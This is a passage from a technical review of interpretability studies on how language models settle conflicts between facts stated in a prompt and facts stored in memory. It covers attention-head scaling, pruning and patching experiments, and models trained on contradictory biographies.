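L15H7 mainly writes geographical words, and reversing it didn't work on CounterFact, where both kinds of answer became less common. Another head, L11H11, had a similar effect on the capitals, but its output directions are much harder to interpret.

### Multiplying two or three weights by five

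To make models answer from memory, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the last position to the attribute position in the heads that most favour the factual answer, two in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia-6.9B. They tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 worked best in both models. Factual answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 and from 30% to about 50% in Pythia. This changed two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights on a prompt, and three of Pythia's 270,848.

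Campregher and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment on the original 10,000 prompts and got almost the same result:

| Factor | Factual answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (no change) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

In their run, a factor of 10 worked slightly better than a factor of 5. With a factor of 100, the model almost always gave an answer that was neither the factual nor the counterfactual one.

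Dotsinski and colleagues found that strengthening the heads by a factor of 5 raised the number of factual answers on the refiltered GPT-2 prompts from 304 to 2,722 out of 6,098. They call this "ablation", though the word usually means removing a component.

To check that the choice of heads matters, Campregher and colleagues multiplied attention weights by the same factors in randomly chosen heads from the same layers of GPT-2, using four random draws. At factors up to 10, the model still gave the counterfactual answer on most prompts, and at higher factors it sometimes gave neither answer. Multiplying attention weights in arbitrary heads therefore doesn't restore the factual answer.

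The results are less favourable when Campregher and colleagues split the prompts by whether the subject's name contains the answer. With a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 71% of the prompts with such names but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of those others it gave neither the factual nor the counterfactual answer. About five-sixths of all the factual answers at this setting came from prompts where the name contains the answer. In Pythia the two groups differed much less, but factual answers on the other prompts rose only from about 30% to about 40%.

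Dotsinski and colleagues broke the GPT-2 results down by subject area. Even after strengthening, the factual answer was more common than the counterfactual one in only three areas: "Autos and Vehicles", "Computers and Electronics" and "Internet and Telecom". The researchers suggest that different areas depend on different heads, but leaked answers, which are common in the first two areas, could explain much of the pattern.

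Dotsinski and colleagues switched off Llama 3.1 8B's one strong counterfactual head and, separately, strengthened the two heads that most favour the factual answer. The share of factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%.

### Normal strength and amplified strength

In GPT-2, L10H7 and L11H10 do not seem to decide between "Apple" and "Google" on most prompts. Removing them (a factor of zero) changed the answer on a net 3.5% or so of the prompts, compared with about 46% for a factor of five. The fact wins on few prompts, and most of those wins disappear without these heads. The heads are also active on most other prompts, but "Google" wins anyway.

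The amplified run is also one that no prompt could produce. On any prompt, a head's attention weight on a word is between zero and one. If the weight on "Google" is already above a fifth, multiplying it by five pushes it above one, and a negative factor makes any positive weight negative. These runs show how the later layers respond to an unusually strong or reversed signal, which may have little to do with how the model chooses on an ordinary prompt.

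Yu and colleagues kept the head and factor that changed the most answers, so a large effect on similar prompts partly reflects the search. Testing random heads with the same factors is useful, but it doesn't show whether another head would work as well with a factor or more complex edit chosen for that head. L11H11 did about as well as L15H7, and random heads often matched the selected ones in Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness. If several heads can each control an answer, control by one of them is weak evidence that the model normally relies on it.

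The evidence that these heads normally influence the answer would be stronger if their unamplified contributions differed between prompts where the model answers "Apple" and otherwise similar prompts where it answers "Google". Removing the heads also comes closer to testing their normal role than amplifying them does, although other heads may compensate and an output of zero may itself be unusual.

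### Pruning memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) control the answer with PH3, a method that finds heads working against the desired answer and sets their outputs to zero. The prompts state a false capital and ask for the real one, which each model has already learned. They run the model three times to score how much a head supports the false answer.

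1. Run it on the original prompt, for example one that claims the capital of France is Rome, and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces "Rome", and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from the original run, except for the head under test, which gets its output from the corrupted run.

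The score is the change in the lead of the false answer:

$$S = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{one head replaced}}$$

A positive score means the head's normal output helps produce "Rome", the prompt's answer. Holding the other heads fixed keeps their responses to the change out of the score, which an earlier gradient-based version could not do. To make the model follow the prompt, Jin and colleagues prune the heads with the lowest scores. They use a similar score for the remembered answer, "Paris", to choose which heads to prune when they want that answer instead. They choose how many heads to prune by testing on separate prompts.

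Across eight models, pruning raised the average share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. In the other direction, it raised the share of false capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%. The averages hide some differences between models:

| Model | Remembered capital, before | Remembered capital, after pruning for memory | False capital, before | False capital, after pruning for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
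| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 97.4% |

Simply instructing GPT-2 XL to answer from memory backfired, and the share of remembered capitals fell to 12.5%.

Pruning could thus make the model answer from memory more often, which Yu and colleagues had found difficult with a single head, probably because several heads copy the false capital and the others still do so when one is weakened. The remembered answer seems to be available in most cases once enough heads stop copying, even if recall isn't strengthened.

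The same heads had weaker effects on other relations. In GPT-2 XL, pruning heads to favor memory raised the share of remembered answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. Pruning also helped the models answer ordinary questions from five retrieved passages, raising the share of correct answers they recovered by 6.2 points on average.

Jin and colleagues say that memory heads and context heads may have exclusive roles, but they acknowledge that the heads may also have other functions and that they did not test how pruning affects other abilities.

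### Heads that switch roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads keep these roles when the false claim gets longer. They compared prompts with no false claim, prompts that open with a single false sentence, such as "LeBron James plays tennis", and prompts in which a paragraph elaborates on the falsehood.

In Gemma 2B, heads L9H3 and L13H5 look like memory heads on short prompts and context heads on long ones. When the falsehood was a single sentence, removing L9H3 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points, and removing L13H5 raised it by 11. They were among the four heads whose removal most favoured the prompt's answer. When the falsehood was a paragraph, removing L9H3 lowered the probability by 17 points, and removing L13H5 lowered it by 13.

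Interventions can also interfere with each other. On the paragraph prompts, the desired answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing each one alone helped.

Li and colleagues explain this with a transformer that has two layers and one head in each. The first head marks each token with the one before it, as in ordinary induction. The second can then find the word to copy, but it can also attend to the subject and write the remembered answer. If its raw attention scores for the word to copy and the subject are $C_1$ and $C_2$, and it writes the two answers with strengths $C_3$ and $C_4$, then the model answers from memory when

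$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

So the second head is neither a memory head nor a context head. The paper also shows that, in a simplified version, gradient descent can produce such a head when a model trains on both copying and recall.

Now suppose the model normally copies "Google". Removing the first head leaves the second with no way to find the word to copy, so it recalls "Apple" instead. Removing the second head as well deletes that answer too. With invented numbers, the second head contributes:

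| Intervention | "Google" | "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Remove the first head | 0 | 2 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract what both heads wrote in the normal run | −3 | 1 |

The last row is the idea behind their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"). To choose heads, Li and colleagues scale each one up and down and record how the desired answer's probability changes, using only four examples, each in all three kinds of prompt. They keep heads whose scaling never lowers that probability in any of the three conditions, then take the best five or ten to strengthen and the same number to weaken. To answer a question, JuICE first runs the model unchanged and saves these heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds a positive or negative multiple of each saved output to the head's new output. The correction for a late head therefore doesn't depend on how earlier corrections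 have changed its input.

They tested the method on six types of fact, including capitals, athletes' sports and company founders, with heads chosen only on capitals. These are the average percentages of correct answers from memory:

| Model | Method | No false claim | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Pruning with PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
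| Gemma 2B | Scaling in one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2B | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pruning with PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Scaling in one run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

The column without a false claim shows whether pruning has side effects, a question Jin and colleagues had left unanswered. Pruning lowered ordinary recall by 17 points in Gemma but did not lower it in Llama.

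JuICE can also make models follow the prompt more often. On five datasets where the model should do so, such as proverbs that it has to finish with an unusual word, average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma and from 43.4% to 66.8% in Llama. Pruning reached 60.0% and 55.6%. JuICE requires an extra run and memory for the saved outputs.

The Llama results make it less likely that the small gain in Llama 3.1 8B is a property of the model. Dotsinski and colleagues changed only one or two heads, chosen by direct attribution, which may be unreliable in that model. Li and colleagues changed more heads and chose them by measuring the effect of scaling them. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ. JuICE's success also doesn't show which heads normally determine the answer, because its search selects heads that are useful to scale, and the method can subtract up to three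 times a head's normal output.

### When a picture contradicts common knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied attention scaling to models that accept images. They built prompts from pictures of implausible scenes. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the". Adding the picture lowers the probability LLaVA-NeXT 7B gives "moon" from 78% to 17% and raises that of "sun" to 26%. The researchers kept 436 such examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma 3 12B.

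In each model, they used direct attribution to pick the 20 heads that most favour the common-sense answer and the 20 that most favour the pictured answer. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favour the pictured answer give about 60% of their attention at the last position to the image, compared with nearly 30% for the common-sense heads and 22% for the average head.

They then scaled both groups at once, again after the softmax and only at the last position:

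$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{image}} \quad \text{in heads that favour the picture}$$

$$A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}} \quad \text{in heads that favour common sense}$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards "moon" and a negative one towards "sun". Without the intervention, LLaVA-NeXT gave the common-sense answer in 27% of the examples. The intervention could raise this to 74% or lower it to 16%. In Gemma 3, it rose to 83% from a baseline that the paper reports as 18% in one place and 24% in another. Scaling 100 random heads made little difference. The main results were similar on a second set of more realistic pictures. Because the intervention changes both groups together, the scores don't show how much each one contributes.

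Ortu and colleagues also tested whether the picture-favouring heads handle vision in general. They suppressed these heads' attention to the image on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pictures, and accuracy did not change. Removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. They conclude that the model uses these heads specifically for conflicts. The test shows that the model can answer such questions without them, but these heads may still normally help with ordinary pictures, since other heads could be compensating when they are suppressed.

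They also changed the picture while leaving the heads' strength alone. In LLaVA-NeXT, they deleted the 10% to 30% of the image that the picture-favouring heads attend to most. This sharply increased the share of common-sense answers, which eventually levelled off at around 80%, while deleting random parts had little effect. So these heads do attend to the part of the picture that causes the conflict, such as the sun above the wolf, although other heads may too.

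## Training models on contradictory facts

In the iPhone example, the false answer comes from the prompt itself and the true one from the model's weights. A model can also learn both answers from training texts that contradict each other, which researchers call an intra-memory conflict. If neither answer appears in the prompt, the heads that copy words and those that suppress copies have no answer to attend to, so the choice must depend on something else.

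In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts on purpose and looked for the layers and attention heads that affect which answer the model gives.

### Two biographies for one person

Their dataset, SynWikiBio, describes 2,000 invented people in the style of short Wikipedia biographies. Half have one biography each, and the other half have two that disagree about the person's university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The researchers made up these names from random letters and discarded any that occur in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages modelled on GPT-2's training data. Each name begins with a different token, so the first token identifies the answer.

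They then continued training GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B on all 3,000 biographies. Suppose a model gives the first university probability $p$ and the second $1-p$. If both are equally common in training, its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Training should therefore push the model towards an even split. Over all the conflicted people, GPT-2 XL came close, with an average lead of only 1.7 percentage points for the first answer. For individual people, though, one answer led the other by 27 points on average. The model leaned towards the first biography for some people and towards the second for others. All four models gave the second biography's answer for about half of the 1,000 people.

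For comparison, Pham and colleagues used real topics from DynamicQA, a dataset that Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. It has 5,689 questions, each with a short passage that contains the answer:

| Type of fact | Questions | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 2,500 | Nobody has edited the fact on Wikidata |
| Temporal | 2,495 | Wikidata records more than one edit |
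| Disputable | 694 | Editors of a controversial Wikipedia article replaced one answer with another and then reversed the change |

Pham and colleagues trained models on 2,000 of these passages, half of which contradict another passage. They created the contradictions by inserting the alternative answer that DynamicQA supplies. For static and temporal facts, that alternative is just a similar entity, so some of these "real-world" conflicts are as artificial as Cavalli's two universities. Unlike in the Cavalli example, though, the people and places involved had probably appeared in the models' earlier training data.

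### One prompt, two models

Ordinary activation patching takes its replacement activations from a second prompt. To push the conflicted model towards answering "Ukopnwm" for Cavalli, the researchers first used a prompt about another person who attended Ukopnwm and has only one biography. But that person has a different name, birthday and birthplace, so the patch carries traces of these as well as the university.

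To remove this confound, they trained a second copy of each original model on the same 2,000 people without the contradicting biographies, so that they could use the same prompt in both models.

1. Run the clean model on the prompt about Cavalli and save the output of one component at the last position, for example the attention block in layer 44.
2. Run the conflicted model on the same prompt, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
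3. Check whether the answer flips from "Ohfgrgr" to "Ukopnwm".

*Weight Patching* (2026) explains that this kind of patching keeps the input fixed and changes only the model that supplies the activation. The method comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, in which Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied why training on arithmetic makes Llama 7B better at tracking which object is in which box. When they inserted the outputs of one group of heads from the arithmetic-trained models into the original model, its accuracy rose to match that of the trained models. This could have failed, because further training could have changed how the model encodes information. Pham and colleagues also need two models with a common origin to still encode information similarly.

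The clean model had seen fewer biographies, and so fewer mentions of each university. In a control experiment on GPT-2 XL and Qwen3 4B, the researchers reassigned the facts from the removed biographies to new people, so that both models saw the university names equally often. The results hardly changed.

However, contradictory training may have other side effects. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models lost unrelated facts after training on 1,000 statements that contradicted what they had recently learned. Here the contradictions were mixed in from the start, but an activation from the clean model could still repair some general damage as well as remove the conflict.

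### Uncertainty in the last layers

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the models' uncertainty at each layer as entropy. Entropy is 0 bits when a prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two answers. In GPT-2 XL, whose 48 layers they number from 0 to 47, entropy fell similarly in the clean and conflicted models until layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean model but rose towards 1 in the conflicted one. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

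The final values are unsurprising, because training on two equally common answers should leave the model uncertain. Pham and colleagues infer from the late separation that the model forms a prediction early and that the competing fact affects it only in the last layers. But entropy doesn't show which token an intermediate prediction favours. And, as with the lens readings of the "Redefine" prompts, layer 40 is only the latest point at which the conflict could begin.

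### Patching layers and heads

For the patching tests, the researchers kept only the people and passages for which the conflicted model gave the second answer, and counted how often a patch changed that answer to the first. They replaced three things in turn: a whole attention layer, a set of 30 heads chosen separately for each prompt, and a fixed set of heads that recur across prompts. They used direct logit attribution to choose the 30 heads that added most to the second answer. A head counted as recurrent if it was among the top contributors to either answer in at least half the cases.

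| Model and data | Best single layer | 30 heads chosen per prompt | Recurrent heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, invented people | 21.4% (layer 44) | 68.1% | 4.7% (5 heads) |
| GPT-2 XL, DynamicQA | 14.1% (layer 46) | 47.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, invented people | 61.9% (layer 14) | 80.5% | 46.9% (27 heads) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, DynamicQA | 42.5% (layer 14) | 52.6% | 29.3% |
| OPT 2.7B, invented people | 66.5% (layer 28) | 97.8% | 33.1% (14 heads) |
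| OPT 2.7B, DynamicQA | 30.3% (layer 28) | 61.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, invented people | 58.6% (layer 35) | 92.1% | 51.5% (24 heads) |
| Qwen3 4B, DynamicQA | 27.4% (layer 33) | 35.4% | 14.2% |

The best layer is close to the end in every model (Llama has 16 layers, OPT 32 and Qwen 36). As in causal tracing, this is partly because the patch is applied at the last position. Patching from a different person within the conflicted model gave similar rates for the invented people, from 23.5% in GPT-2 XL to 72.6% in Llama, so the differences between people were probably not a serious problem. The main benefit of using two models is that it removes the need for a second, unconflicted subject with the right answer, which DynamicQA rarely offers.

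Selected heads did better than the best layer in every row, although one layer contains about as many heads (25 to 32). The comparison favours the heads, because the researchers chose new heads for each prompt but kept the same layer. Strengthening the heads that support the first answer worked even better in most cases. JuICE, which reinforces heads in a second run, flipped 84% to 99% of the answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of those on DynamicQA.

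GPT-2 XL's low rates don't necessarily mean that it handles conflict differently, because patching 30 heads replaced only 2.5% of its 1,200 heads, compared with 6% of Llama's. When Pham and colleagues patched more heads, the rate in both models rose steeply until they had replaced about 5% of the heads. In OPT and Qwen, it levelled off once they had replaced about 2%.

Many of the selected heads supported both answers. After the researchers dropped these from the selection, an average of 7 to 14 of the 30 heads remained for the invented people and 5 to 11 for DynamicQA. For the invented people, setting only the remaining heads to zero flipped 82% to 99% of the answers in Llama, OPT and Qwen, whereas setting all 30 to zero had flipped fewer than half. A likely reason is that some of the 30 heads promote universities in general, much like the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found,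 so removing them also hurts the desired answer.

On DynamicQA, the same filtering made this intervention slightly or considerably less effective. Pham and colleagues suggest that both answers had already appeared in many other texts the models were trained on, so fewer heads would distinguish between them.

### Is there a common conflict circuit?

If models had a general mechanism for settling contradictions, patching it should change the answer in most cases. Patching the recurrent heads did not do this, particularly on DynamicQA, where it flipped between 3% and 29% of answers. Pham and colleagues propose instead that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and that the prompt determines which circuit produces the stronger signal. On this view, the model adds up the support for each university and outputs the one with more, without needing to detect that the facts disagree.

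They don't claim to have ruled out a common circuit, and their results don't rule one out. In GPT-2 XL, the test covered only five heads. In Llama, the fixed set of recurrent heads is almost the same size as the prompt-specific sets, and it flipped 47% of the answers about invented people, compared with 81% for the prompt-specific sets. That is well short of full control, but it's a large effect for heads chosen without regard to the particular person.

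The search could also miss relevant heads because it ranks heads by how much they directly add to an answer. It would miss a head that mainly lowers an answer, as L10H7 and L11H10 do in GPT-2 small, or one that works through later components. Nobody has yet traced the two proposed circuits from a person's name to the competing universities.

### What patches at the last position miss

Pham and colleagues intervened only at the last position, so their study can't show whether the vector at "Niels Cavalli" contains one university, both or neither. They also focused on attention, because it contributed more than the MLP blocks in their lens readings, and did not test comparable interventions on MLPs.

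In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing evidence by swapping weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-2 XL, on made-up facts about films. One dataset shuffles real actors and films, so that Keanu Reeves appears in *The Departed* with Meryl Streep. As a model processes a prompt, the researchers can use the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the rest. Unlike a patched activation, a swapped weight matrix changes only what one component does with its current input.

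For the prompt "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", using the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and the last token nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost no correct answers. Sometimes either place alone was enough. Training can therefore make a new association take effect at the subject, at the end of the prompt, or at both. Nief and colleagues call the route through the name "enrichment" and the route through the last token "recall". They count an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five tokens, and they don't measure competition with the actor's real co-stars.

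In a summary of the study, Nief reports that recall at the last token depends mainly on MLPs in the final layers and on attention's output matrices. Without the new output matrices, top-five accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Late MLPs may well matter for recalling Cavalli's university too, and an intervention on attention alone would miss much of their role.

Earlier positions can also matter after other kinds of fine-tuning. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied a fine-tuned model's attention keys and values into the original model. This transferred habits such as answering in German but mostly failed to transfer skills such as converting text into structured data, and they did not test whether it transfers facts.

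The conflicts in SynWikiBio also come from a short period of intensive training. GPT-2 XL trained on the biographies for 40 epochs and Qwen3 4B for 20. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) finds that training on new people can rapidly erode a model's stored facts about earlier people, while its attention patterns change little. Contradictions that build up over ordinary pretraining, scattered through millions of texts, might be stored differently in the weights.

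### What makes one answer stronger

Frequency in the training data helps determine which signal is stronger. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors followed a consistent false rule and both kinds of solution were equally common, the models generally showed no preference for the correct ones. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% at 80 to 20.

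When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability shared among it and all the possible errors. One kind of consistent error also received somewhat less probability than the correct solution, so consistency alone doesn't fully explain the results.

Comparing the truth with a single error would have exaggerated the effect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to the correct answer and 10% to each of five errors. The correct answer is then five times as likely as any one error, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. In Krestnikov's experiment, such comparisons favoured the correct solution 87% of the time. SynWikiBio avoids this problem because each person with conflicting information has only two competing answers.

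The style of a text can also affect which of two contradictory facts a model prefers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on contradictory facts about 1,000 invented people, with each version written in a different style. When tested on short, plain sentences, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of cases, and preferred correctly spelled texts to misspelled ones in 59.5%. It still preferred the newspaper version when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it was not just favoring the version whose style matched the test.

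They suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added neutral texts that agreed with one group more often than the other. The model then preferred the better-supported group's claims about other people, for whom neither version had extra support. Adding supporting texts could also erase the model's preference for newspapers over novels, and it reversed the preference when nine in ten of those texts agreed with the novels. Agreement elsewhere in the data can thus affect how strongly a model learns a claim, even if the later prompt doesn't mention the claim's source.

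### When the prompt meets a divided memory

Marjanović and colleagues found on DynamicQA that a passage in the prompt changed models' answers more easily for static facts than for temporal or disputable ones, even though one might expect a model that remembers two answers to accept a third more readily. Llama 2 7B switched to the passage's answer for 78% of the static cases, 61% of the temporal ones and 64% of the disputable ones. Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B were also most easily swayed on static facts. Among temporal facts, the passage tended to shift the model's answer less when the fact had more Wikidata edits, though the correlation was weak (−0.27).

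They conclude that conflict in memory makes facts harder to update through the prompt. But the number of edits is only a proxy for what a model read in training, and the groups of questions may differ in other ways. Without a passage, Llama 2 answered 13% of the static questions and 10% of the temporal ones correctly, so it may have had no clear memory of many of the facts.

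## Changing the wording, the relation and the model

Marjanović and colleagues had to infer from Wikidata edits what their models' training data contained. The Pythia models' training data, a collection called the Pile, is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often the names of countries and capitals appear in its 210 million documents. They compared these counts with the models' answers to prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland. The more often a country appears in the Pile, the more often a model answers with its true capital. Models are also less likely to repeat a false capital that appears often, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir in Micronesia, however common the country in the prompt is.

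Induction alone would not explain this second effect, because induction doesn't depend on how famous the copied city is. Perhaps the model also recalls that Beijing is the capital of China, which would make it less likely to name Beijing as the capital of Poland, but the counts aren't enough to test this.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the comparison on 31 models. Most developers don't publish their training data, so they estimated each country's frequency from web pages, Wikipedia and news. They measured the trend with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the more frequent country always has the higher share of remembered answers and 0 if there is no trend. In 17 models, the correlation was at least 0.3 and the share was at least five points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest. The largest Qwen3 models showed no such effect:

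| Model | Remembered capital, rarest tenth | Remembered capital, most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so the large ones may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well. The estimated frequencies may also differ from those in Qwen's data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it almost never gives the remembered capital on this prompt, so frequency can make little difference. That can't explain the flat result for Qwen3-Base-14B, which answers about a quarter of the questions from memory.

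### When the two answers are similar

Ortu and colleagues sorted their "Redefine" prompts into ten equal groups by how similar the two answers are in meaning, as measured by Word2Vec, an older model that represents words as vectors. The factual answer won more often when the two were more alike. In Pythia-6.9B, it won in almost 45% of the most similar cases, compared with 30% overall. They describe this as confusion, although the model gives the true answer more often in these cases.

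A head that copies "Google" might also raise the logits of related words such as "Apple", which would narrow the gap between them. But the apparent effect of similarity may come from the type of question. Two languages could be closer in Word2Vec than two companies, and Campregher and colleagues found that the heads' margins depend on the type of answer. Comparing similar and dissimilar pairs within a single relation would separate these explanations.

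### Larger models know more facts

Fouilhé and colleagues tested five relations besides capitals, using prompts from ParaConflict, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for their work on attention heads. Across all six relations, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of remembered answers was 0.53.

A model can't answer from memory if it never learned the fact, so the researchers also asked for each fact without putting a false statement in the prompt. Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% in the smallest model they tested to 53% in the largest. No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, produced the right author for any of the books. So when these models repeat a false author, it isn't evidence that the prompt overrode a memorized answer.

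Almost all models with at least 1.4 billion parameters can recall most of the capitals and official languages. The correlation with size was weakest for these two relations, at 0.48 and 0.43, and was between 0.77 and 0.81 for the other four. Much of the overall size effect may therefore come from larger models having stored more facts, rather than from their handling conflict differently. Size doesn't reliably predict the results within a model family either. On the capitals prompts, Pythia-2.8B gave the remembered answer about 64% of the time, Pythia-6.9B about 34% and Pythia-12B about 44%.

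In longer texts, a model's size seems to do little to stop it from repeating false statements. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in texts of 31 lines. Every attention-based model with at least 410 million parameters repeated the false fact on at least 94.6% of the items, and the number of facts a model knew barely predicted whether it would do so. State-space models, which carry a running summary forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, repeated it 53% of the time on average, compared with 91% for the attention-based models. When two models with 2.8 billion parameters and the same training data were compared, there were 90 items on which only Pythia repeated the falsehood and 6 on which only the state-space model Mamba did. These results support the view that attention does much of the copying, and they don't depend on interpreting a model's internal vectors.

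### Repeating the sentence or asking a question

Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence in the "Redefine" template with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", and also tried other opening words. The table gives the share of GPT-2 small's answers that were factual, counting only factual and counterfactual answers. The last column shows this share after they multiplied the attention of heads L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer by five.

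| Opening | Ending | Factual, normal | Factual, heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Fact Check | Repeated sentence | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| Verify | Repeated sentence | 4.3% | 42.7% |
| Redefine | Repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| Validate | Repeated sentence | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Assess | Repeated sentence | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Redefine | Question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

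Phrasing the prompt as a question helped the factual answer about as much as strengthening the two heads did. The comparison is slightly inexact because the questions cover a different selection of facts, limited to those GPT-2 can still answer in question form. The 94% factual share also leaves out the 1,403 prompts that got neither answer, and including them lowers it to 64%. In Pythia-6.9B, the question put the factual token ahead on average, while Llama 3.1 8B seemed the least affected.

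Dotsinski and colleagues expected the opening word to make no difference, but it made some. "Redefine" is an instruction to accept the new statement, yet GPT-2 gave the true answer more often after "Redefine" than after "Fact Check" or "Verify". At least in this small model, the false answers probably come from completing a repeated string rather than from following the first word as an instruction. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Assess" and "Validate" express doubt, whereas "Review" and "Fact Check" often introduce articles that support a claim. "Verify" doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also expresses doubt. Campregher and colleagues tried nine more openings, including "Repeat" and "Pretend the following is true". The main heads in GPT-2 kept supporting the same answers, with some variation in strength.

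Campregher and colleagues also varied the sentences themselves. Besides the plain form, they used "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" and "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by", and combined the three forms in every possible way. These are GPT-2's factual answers out of 10,000 when the attention of the same two heads to the false answer is multiplied by different factors:

| False statement | Sentence to complete | Factor 0 | Factor 1 (normal) | Factor 5 | Factor 10 |
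|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 65 | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| Plain | Consider | 87 | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 |
| Plain | Many people know | 98 | 749 | 6,066 | 3,474 |
| Consider | Plain | 506 | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| Consider | Consider | 6 | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| Consider | Many people know | 19 | 259 | 5,636 | 4,794 |
| Many people know | Plain | 451 | 1,928 | 6,988 | 3,817 |
| Many people know | Consider | 79 | 761 | 6,126 | 3,264 |
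| Many people know | Many people know | 2 | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 |

For each form of the false statement, the model gives the factual answer least often when the second sentence has the same form. Factual answers are rarest when the repeated form is one of the longer ones, perhaps because induction heads have more text to match. Even pairs with different forms share the words just before the answer, such as "was developed by", so the model can still copy the false answer. The model gives 2,186 factual answers when a plain sentence follows a "Consider" statement, but only 603 when the order is reversed. Ortu and colleagues had selected the facts by testing GPT-2's recall on plain sentences, so the model may recall them less well in other forms.

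Strengthening the heads helps in all nine combinations, but the best factor is ten when the sentences match and five when they don't. The heads' influence at normal strength varies even more. Setting their attention to the false answer to zero makes the factual answer lose on a net 17% of the prompts that pair a "Consider" statement with a plain sentence, about five times its loss on the original template. Copying is so strong on that template that the false answer usually wins either way.

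### The same question in newer models

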